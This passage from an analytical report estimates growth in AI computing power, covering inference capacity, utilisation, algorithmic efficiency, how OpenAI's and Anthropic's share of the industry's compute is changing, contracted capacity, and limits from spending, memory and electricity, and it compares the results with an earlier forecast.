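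The 90% range covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type vendors sold, but not errors in the index, which ignores how mature each chip's software is. When Epoch AI tested the index with a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If every chip falls short by half, growth was still 4.6×. But GB300s and closely related chips made up 47% of the capacity in mid-2026 and almost none a year earlier, so if only they fall short by half, growth was about 3.5×.

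#### How much the workload matters

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4× a year. It found that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1× a year and total arithmetic speed 3.4×, and that arithmetic speed would determine how fast capacity grew in the long run.

The estimates probably differ partly because they make different assumptions about caching. In May, Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the chips had to process up to 128,000 input tokens before answering. The index assumes that nearly all the input is already cached, which leaves little arithmetic to do and makes memory more important. The May figure is also a long-run trend, while the 4.6× figure covers a single year in which Blackwell replaced Hopper.

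Chips' memory bandwidth has sometimes grown more slowly than their computing performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years, while computing performance doubled every 2.3 years. Over the period it covered, a unit based on memory bandwidth would have shown slower growth than one based on arithmetic.

A rack's inference capacity also depends on how fast each user expects an answer. Nexithon Technologies cites tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, the generation after Blackwell, by the benchmarking group MLCommons. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, a rack produced about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, the same type of rack produced only 804 a second, about a sixtieth as many, but each user got 161.

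Vendors can report performance under the conditions that suit them best. Nvidia claims that the GB300 can serve up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200, but this figure is for one model and one required speed, and "up to" suggests that it is the best case. Adjusting Epoch AI's factor of eight for the power each chip needs gives a factor of only about five per megawatt.

Growth in inference capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If annual additions grow at that rate, total capacity will grow about 3.6× in the next year. Epoch AI expects capacity per chip to rise about 2.2× from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, far less than the eightfold rise from the H200 to the GB300.

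#### What the change of unit does to OpenAI's lead

The table roughly compares OpenAI's growth in 2025 with the industry's, with extra weight given to Blackwells. Blackwells made up about 63% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, based on the estimates given earlier, and about 40% of the industry's operating total, up from almost none of either a year earlier. The mid-2026 data give a weight of 2.7 for each H100e of Blackwell. The table also uses a weight of 2, because most Blackwells running in 2025 were GB200s, which have less memory than GB300s.

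| Weight of each Blackwell H100e | OpenAI's growth | Industry's growth | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain H100e) | 4.5× | 3.3× | 1.38 |
| 2 | 7.4× | 4.6× | 1.6 |
| 2.7 | 9.4× | 5.5× | 1.7 |

OpenAI's lead widens because Blackwells make up more of its estimated fleet than of the industry's. If Blackwells took up only half of OpenAI's new power, the lead would be about 1.4 with either of the higher weights. This suggests that H100e doesn't overstate OpenAI's lead in inference, but the result depends on a chip mix that OpenAI has never disclosed.

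### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. Epoch AI estimated it for inference by comparing its calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. The calculations matched the runs best with utilisation set at 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth, although the bandwidth figure also accounts for time lost moving data between chips.

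Utilisation can change without new hardware. In the latest round of a standard industry test, software tuning raised training performance on the same chips by about 20% for AMD and 20% to 85% for Nvidia, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

Capacity estimates leave utilisation out because developers don't publish it and because it varies from job to job. It affects growth only if it changes:

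growth in useful work = growth in computing power × (utilisation at the end ÷ utilisation at the start)

If OpenAI's average utilisation rose from 30% to 36% in 2025, its useful work grew 5.4× instead of 4.5×. But better software for Nvidia's chips helps most of Nvidia's customers, so the industry's useful work would have grown faster too.

New chips may run less efficiently until engineers learn to use them, which would hurt a fast-growing developer more. If chips less than a year old reached 30% of their peak and older ones reached 40%, OpenAI's lead over the industry in 2025 would fall from 1.38 to about 1.32.

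### Research and serving users

A developer's total computing power also doesn't show how the developer uses it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and development (including training) and inference in 2025, and that research and development had a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI doesn't say how much larger.

Based on OpenAI's reported spending, training and research made up 74% of the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI counts for 2024, assuming OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. The share would be 69% with one year and 77% with three. The table applies these shares, and a lower one of 60%, to total growth of 4.5×, with research's share at 50% in 2025.

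| Research share in 2024 | Growth in research computing power | Growth in computing power for users |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.8× | 5.6× |
| 69% | 3.3× | 7.3× |
| 74% | 3.1× | 8.5× |
| 77% | 2.9× | 9.8× |

OpenAI's research computing power therefore probably grew about 3×, a third less than its total computing power did and slightly less than the industry's 3.3×. Most of the computing power OpenAI added in 2025 went to serving users. If its total grew only 3.2×, as its cloud spending suggests, its research computing power only a little more than doubled.

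These shares are yearly averages, while the 4.5× growth is measured between year-ends, so the result is approximate. For example, if research's share fell to 70% by December 2024 and 45% by December 2025, its computing power grew 2.9×.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may also be smaller in research computing power than in total computing power. Tom's Hardware reported, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that most of the company's computing power goes to research and development. If that was already true at the end of 2025, Anthropic had at least 600,000 H100 equivalents for research, compared with about 870,000 at OpenAI.

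#### Training runs

The computation used to train leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×, according to Epoch AI. That is faster than OpenAI's research computing power grew in 2025, and faster than Epoch AI's estimate for its total. But a training run is measured in total operations, whereas H100e measures operations per second:

operations in a run = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

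Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That would take about seven weeks on 200,000 H100e running at 30% of peak. A developer can double the size of a run without buying chips by training for twice as long or using twice as many of the chips it already has.

OpenAI had plenty of room to give final training runs a larger share of its research computing power, since most of it went to experiments and other research in 2024. But if training runs keep growing 5× a year while research computing power grows 3.1×, a run that starts with a tenth of the research chips will need all of them in less than five years, unless runs also get longer.

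### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning they find ways to get the same performance from less computation. Effective compute, in the strict sense given earlier, is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

To estimate the change in algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a fixed level of performance and compare the computation needed to reach it at two dates:

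growth in algorithmic efficiency = operations needed at the first date ÷ operations needed at the second

If reaching a given test score took 10²⁵ operations one year and 2.5 × 10²⁴ the next, efficiency grew 4×. Developers rarely train models to exactly the same score, so researchers have to estimate the missing data points from models that differ in size, data and purpose. The result also depends on which test they use.

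*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to language models published from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3× a year.

Later estimates of efficiency gains are higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a common scale and estimated gains of about 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated 16× to 60× a year for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the computation needed to match an earlier leading model. Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, since a developer can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. Scher's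 figures are therefore a poor guide to the leading developer's efficiency gains.

The most recent evidence is about prices. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI study's finding that the cost of answering a question from a difficult science test, using models that get at least 81.25% right, has fallen about 13× a year. Chips that do about 30% more work per dollar each year would explain only a small part of that, leaving roughly 10× a year. Lower profit margins could explain some of the rest. A developer can also spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run, which lowers the price of an answer without making training more efficient.

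The table combines each estimate with growth of 4× a year in computing power, the rounded figure for OpenAI.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 12× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 24× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, full range | 1× to 50× | 4× to 200× |
| Scher, catch-up progress | 16× to 60× | 64× to 240× |

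Over two years, effective compute grows 144-fold if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and 576-fold if it improves 6× a year. This uncertainty about algorithms is far larger than any uncertainty about OpenAI's power capacity.

#### Why this multiplier doesn't enlarge OpenAI's lead

A comparison of effective compute has to count algorithmic gains for the whole industry, not only for OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI's compute grew 4.5× and the industry's grew 3.3×. If algorithms improved 3× for both, their effective compute grew 13.5× and 9.9×, and the ratio between the two is still 1.38. Applying the 3× gain to OpenAI alone makes its growth look about four times the industry's, but this wrongly assumes that no one else's algorithms improved.

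Methods spread quickly through published papers, free models and staff who change employers. By May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's capabilities index as GPT-5 had in August 2025. It was still 8 points behind OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, released in April. Scores can't show how much of the catching up came from better methods and how much from more computation.

OpenAI could still have methods that its competitors lack. If its algorithms are *h* months ahead and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year, then

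advantage in effective compute = a^(h/12)

If algorithms improve 3× a year and OpenAI keeps a steady six-month lead in them, it has about 1.7 times as much effective compute as its chips alone would give it. A steady lead doesn't change OpenAI's growth, because the advantage is the same at both dates. If the lead lengthens from three months to six during a year, OpenAI's effective compute grows an extra 1.3×, or an extra 1.6× if algorithms improve 6× a year.

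An industry average for algorithmic progress is also hard to define, because many of the world's AI chips run systems that select advertisements, rank posts or process video, and a better way to train language models may not improve those systems.

The comparison is more reliable in H100e because researchers can start from published figures for Nvidia's revenue and OpenAI's power capacity. No developer publishes how far ahead its private methods are, and a shift of about three months in that lead could matter as much as the difference between OpenAI's hardware growth and the industry's in 2025.

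## How long developers can outgrow the industry

A developer that grows faster than the industry gains share at a rate set by the ratio of the two growth factors:

share after *t* years = initial share × (developer's growth factor ÷ industry's growth factor)^*t*

Epoch AI illustrates this by treating OpenAI and Anthropic as one developer. It starts the pair at 20% of the world's computing power, close to their combined share at the end of 2025, and assumes their computing power grows 4× a year while the industry's grows 3×. Their share then rises by a third each year, so it doubles to 40% in 2.4 years and reaches 80% in 4.8. The timing depends heavily on how fast the industry grows.

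| Developers' growth | Industry's growth | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 80% | Share at which they need every new chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 | 67% |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 | 50% |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 9.7 | 80% |

Growth in the industry's stock of computing power will slow to 2.5× a year gradually. On the path worked out earlier, which starts with growth of 2.7× in 2026, developers whose computing power grows 4× a year would go from 20% of the industry's stock to 40% after 1.7 years and 80% after 3.2 years.

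The last column of the table comes from a related formula:

share of new capacity = share at start of year × (developers' growth factor − 1) ÷ (industry's growth factor − 1)

If developers hold 20% of the industry's computing power and grow 4× a year while the industry grows 3×, they take 30% of the year's new capacity. When their share reaches 67%, they take all of it, and they can then keep growing 4× a year only if other users give up chips they already have. In Epoch AI's example, the two developers reach this limit after 4.2 years, before their share reaches 80%. If the industry grows 2.5× a year instead, they take all the new capacity after about two years.

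The starting share matters less. A developer that starts at 10% of the industry's computing power instead of 20% needs only one more doubling of its share, which takes 2.4 years in the first case and 1.5 in the second. All five developers combined would reach 100% much sooner, because they already had about 38% at the end of 2025. If their computing power grew 4× a year and the industry's grew 3×, they would get there in 3.4 years.

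### Growth in 2026

In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its planned compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 total. Epoch AI also cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year.

The two figures for OpenAI are consistent. The company paid about $14 billion per gigawatt-year in 2025. At that price, $50 billion buys an average of about 3.5 GW over 2026, which matches steady growth from 1.9 GW to about 5.7 GW. But rental prices rose in 2026. If OpenAI pays 20% more per gigawatt, $50 billion would only get it to about 4.2 GW.

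Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to a November 2026 analysis by Josh You listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Anthropic's compute spending grew even faster than 4× over the past year. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Subtracting the half-year totals leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $2 billion for the same quarter of 2025, which is growth of 4.8×.

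Higher prices explain some of this. Anthropic ran short of capacity and bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs significantly more than its long-term agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. If the average price Anthropic paid for computing rose 20% over the year, its computing power grew about 4×.

Reports of Anthropic's capacity in gigawatts differ. In September, 东方财富网's *Anthropic公司计划年底前建成5吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese news flash, put the company's target for the end of 2026 at 5 GW. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* later cited two people with knowledge of the plans, who expected more than 3.5 GW. Neither report specifies whether its figure is for facility or IT power, but both could be right if the higher one includes cooling and electrical losses, because 5 GW of facility power at a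 PUE of 1.4 is about 3.6 GW of IT power.

The next table converts these forecasts into computing power. It assumes that the chips added in 2026 average 1,150 H100e per megawatt, which is between the figures for the GB300 and the GB200.

| Developer | End of 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Growth in power | Growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 5 to 6 GW | 2.6× to 3.2× | 3.0× to 3.7× |
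| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | 3.5 to 5 GW | 2.5× to 3.6× | 3.0× to 4.5× |

Even the low ends of OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth ranges are above the 2.7× that the industry's stock is on course for, though only by about a tenth, so both companies probably gained share again in 2026. But Epoch AI's assumption of 4× growth is near the top of Anthropic's range and above OpenAI's.

### Capacity in operation, under contract and hoped for

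Much larger numbers appear in the news, most of them for capacity that doesn't exist yet.

| Company | In operation | Under contract | Planned or hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW at end of 2025 | More than 10 GW by April 2026, and later deals | "Low double-digit" GW in 2027 |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW at end of 2025 (OpenAI's estimate) | 14.8 GW signed in 11 months, plus 1 to 2 GW earlier | 7 to 9.5 GW in 2027, over 15 GW in 2028 |
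| SpaceX, including chips it rents out | 1.7 GW in September 2026 | | 2.5 to 3 GW at end of 2026, 13 GW at end of 2027 |

OpenAI's "low double-digit" figure is an internal forecast. Epoch AI calculates that, for example, having 12 GW at the end of 2027 would mean OpenAI's power grows 2.5× a year over two years, down from about 3× a year before.

Anthropic has signed deals for 14.8 GW of capacity, worth about $517 billion, according to a count by The Information cited in ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). Most of that capacity will arrive slowly. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 GW, according to a funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, but the target for 2026 was only 1 GW. About 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs will come between 2027 and 2031 (dates from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*).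 SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported that Anthropic also plans to buy up to 2 GW from AMD. The first of those chips are due in 2027.

The low figure for Anthropic in 2027 comes from The Indian Express, which reports that the company aims to double its 3.5 GW. The high figure comes from Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, which draws on The Information. If Anthropic starts 2027 with 5 GW, even the high figure implies that its power will grow only 1.9× that year.

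Contracts can also fall through. In August 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to lease up to 650 MW at a planned campus in Texas. The agreement ended that autumn after the two sides missed a deadline, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. TensorWave's separate deal with OpenAI is still in place, but OpenAI won't get the full 457 MW until early 2028.

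Anthropic's financial commitments are firmer evidence than its gigawatt targets. The company has committed about $895 billion through 2045, nearly all of it for computing, and about $70 billion of the total falls due within 12 months. It spent roughly $22 billion on computing in the year to September 2026, so payments already under contract would roughly triple its spending in the following year. The comparison is rough because a payment can fall due before or after the computing it covers. Further short-term purchases would add to the total.

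The contracts support fast growth for less time than their size suggests. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. That is 2.6 times the company's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. At 4× growth a year, Anthropic would reach that rate in about eight months and would then need new contracts.

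The most speculative figure comes from Elon Musk, who said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW from his company, SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that this is possible demand and that Anthropic has not announced such an order.

### Taking over chips and adding new ones

A developer can gain share by renting chips that someone else was using or by getting new ones. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained about 280,000 H100e and SpaceXAI lost the same amount, so the world's stock didn't change.

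Anthropic's later agreements with SpaceXAI depend on new construction. Its payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expected in December 2026. If that paid for only the chips at both Colossus sites at the end of 2025, it would work out to more than $7 per H100e-hour, several times the normal rate, so much of the capacity must come from newer chips. Heffernan's *SpaceX* relays Musk's count of 550,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 in late September, five times as many as at the start of the year.

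A developer that gains capacity from another company can also lose it. The initial terms of Anthropic's agreements end in January and March 2027, and either side can then cancel with 90 days' notice. At full delivery the agreements will cost about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic was spending on all its computing in the third quarter. If SpaceX wanted the chips for its own models, Anthropic's share could fall even while the industry kept growing.

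Developers can also take over only a limited share of the industry's computing power. Epoch AI notes that long-term contracts tie up much of the capacity that leading developers don't use, and that buying customers out could be difficult and expensive. Rents for chips on short notice had already risen more than 40% above their February 2026 low, according to Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about 10× a year while the capacity to produce it grows 3.4×, so other users have reasons to keep their chips. The demand figure is highly uncertain because it comes from token counts that don't show how large the models were.

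### The ceiling

OpenAI and Anthropic can't realistically reach 100% of the world's computing power. At the end of 2025, Chinese users had about 10%. Google and Meta used about 16% outside their frontier labs, though some of Google's part went to Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI had another 20%. If these groups keep their shares, OpenAI and Anthropic can reach a combined share of at most about 55%. Starting from 20% and growing 4× a year, they would reach that limit in 3.5 years if the industry grows 3× a year, or in a little over two years if it grows 2.5×.

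After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry, whose growth depends on how much buyers spend and how much computing power each dollar buys:

growth in additions = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

With capital spending growing 70% a year and chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, additions to computing power grow about 2.2× a year, as calculated earlier. The 30% figure may be out of date. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an August 2026 finding by Epoch AI that computing power per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, additions would grow 2.5× a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate from chip sales.

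For the industry's computing power to grow 4× a year, spending would have to rise 3.1× a year if chips improve 30% a year, or 2.7× if they improve 49%. The table starts from Epoch AI's round figure of $1 trillion in AI capital spending in 2027.

| Year | Spending grows 70% a year | 4× growth, chips improve 49% | 4× growth, chips improve 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
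| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $19 trillion | $29 trillion |

One trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly economic output, so by 2030, 4× growth would cost between about a sixth and a quarter of today's output. The table understates the first step, because an industry whose computing stock has been growing 2.6× a year would have to add almost five times as much as it did the year before to reach 4× growth. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

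Even growth of 70% a year will be hard to sustain. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and noted that some of it pays for leases and power contracts for future sites. Epoch AI finds that capital spending already takes up most of these companies' operating profits, so further growth would depend increasingly on borrowing or higher profits.

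The developers' own revenue is the other source of money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, to a yearly rate of more than $40 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* calculates that growth of 47% a quarter would bring in about $200 billion over the next four quarters, well over the $70 billion due. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is nearing saturation, in which case it could struggle to pay for its later commitments. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the risk is greater from 2028 onward than in 2027.

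### Memory, packaging and electricity

More spending can't immediately increase the supply of chips if factories are full. An AI chip needs a logic die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging joins them closely enough to exchange data at high speed. Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks in 2025, while logic dies were not, according to Venkat Somala in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

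Dean had predicted this in April 2025. He expected packaging and memory factories to double their raw capacity each year, but he reduced this to 1.65× because newer chips are harder to make. Logic dies weren't a constraint because AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines in 2023 at TSMC, which makes most AI chips. He calculated that they would use no more than about 40% by 2027 even if chip production doubled every year. After 2027, he expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25× a year. If each chip still improved by 35% a year, additions of computing power would then grow only 1.7× a year. Once the industry's total computing power also slowed to that rate, developers that kept growing 4× a year would double their share of it in less than ten months.

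The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have all invested in Anthropic, which expects the relationships to help it expand its computing capacity. Such ties could raise one developer's share of scarce memory, but they increase the industry's total supply only if the money pays for new factories.

Electricity and labour limit how quickly buyers can use the chips they get. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, described "a huge shortage of the power and labor" needed to meet demand. SpaceX has tried to get around the power shortage by generating its own electricity. It has 89 gas turbines for Colossus 2 that can supply about 2.5 GW, but emissions rules will eventually allow it to run only about 1.24 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Mississippi lets it run the extra turbines until July 2027. After that, even with 1.2 GW from the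 grid, the site would be about 300 MW short and would have to rely on batteries or other sources.

Local opposition is growing too. Voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres in 2026, and in all but one they backed restrictions or rejected proposals that favoured construction, according to *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* (2026). OpenAI responded by promising to pay for the electricity and grid equipment its sites need. It has also agreed to let the utility Georgia Power cut supply to a planned site by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high. In June 2026 federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

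A shortage of power or memory slows the industry's growth, but it has less effect on a developer that can outbid other customers. That developer's share of the industry's computing power then rises faster.

### How the AI 2027 forecast has done

Dean's forecast is the most detailed one old enough to check. Dean predicted that the world's stock of computing power would grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's 3.4×, and that the two or three largest developers would each have 15% to 20% of the total by the end of 2027. The later estimates in the table assume that additions keep growing 2.5× a year.

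| | Dean, April 2025 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 53 million, if the trend holds |
| World stock, end of 2027 | 100 million H100e | About 136 million, if the trend holds |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
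| World AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW planned (OpenAI) |

Dean's forecast was right for the leading company but too low for the rest of the industry. He expected the industry to spend $1 trillion in 2027, but spending may reach that annual rate in 2026. Faster industry growth makes it harder for any developer to gain share.

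OpenAI could still reach the range Dean predicted. If it has 12 GW at the end of 2027 and its fleet becomes 16% to 33% more efficient in 2026 and 33% more efficient in 2027, it will have about 17 to 19.5 million H100e. Assuming a one-quarter lag, about 108 million H100e would be running worldwide, so OpenAI's share would be 16% to 18%, up from 11% at the end of 2025. Anthropic's share would be about 9% to 13% if it reaches 7 to 9.5 GW with similar efficiency gains. Together they would have between a quarter and a third of the world's computing power at the end of 2027, well short of the ceiling.

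### Who expects a slowdown

OpenAI's forecast implies slower growth in power in 2027 than in 2024 or 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep outgrowing the industry through 2026, and then to slow down, dominate the industry, or both within a few years. Dean expected developers to keep gaining share through 2027 and chip production to slow afterwards.

Musk, the most prominent person predicting the opposite, said he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 GW running by the end of 2027, at least four times its target for the end of 2026. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware think adding 10 GW in a year is possible if everything goes well, and they counted 9 GW of potential capacity at the sites they track. But a finished building may still lack chips, permits or a grid connection. SpaceX also rents much of its capacity to Anthropic and others, so even if Musk is right, the growth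 may count toward other developers' totals.

Computing power would keep growing even if capital spending leveled off after 2027. If chips kept improving by 30% per dollar each year, the world's stock, starting from 136 million H100e at the end of 2027, would grow about 1.8× in 2028 and 1.6× in 2029. The computing power of a developer with a constant share of that stock would grow at the same rate, less than half as fast as OpenAI's grew in 2025.
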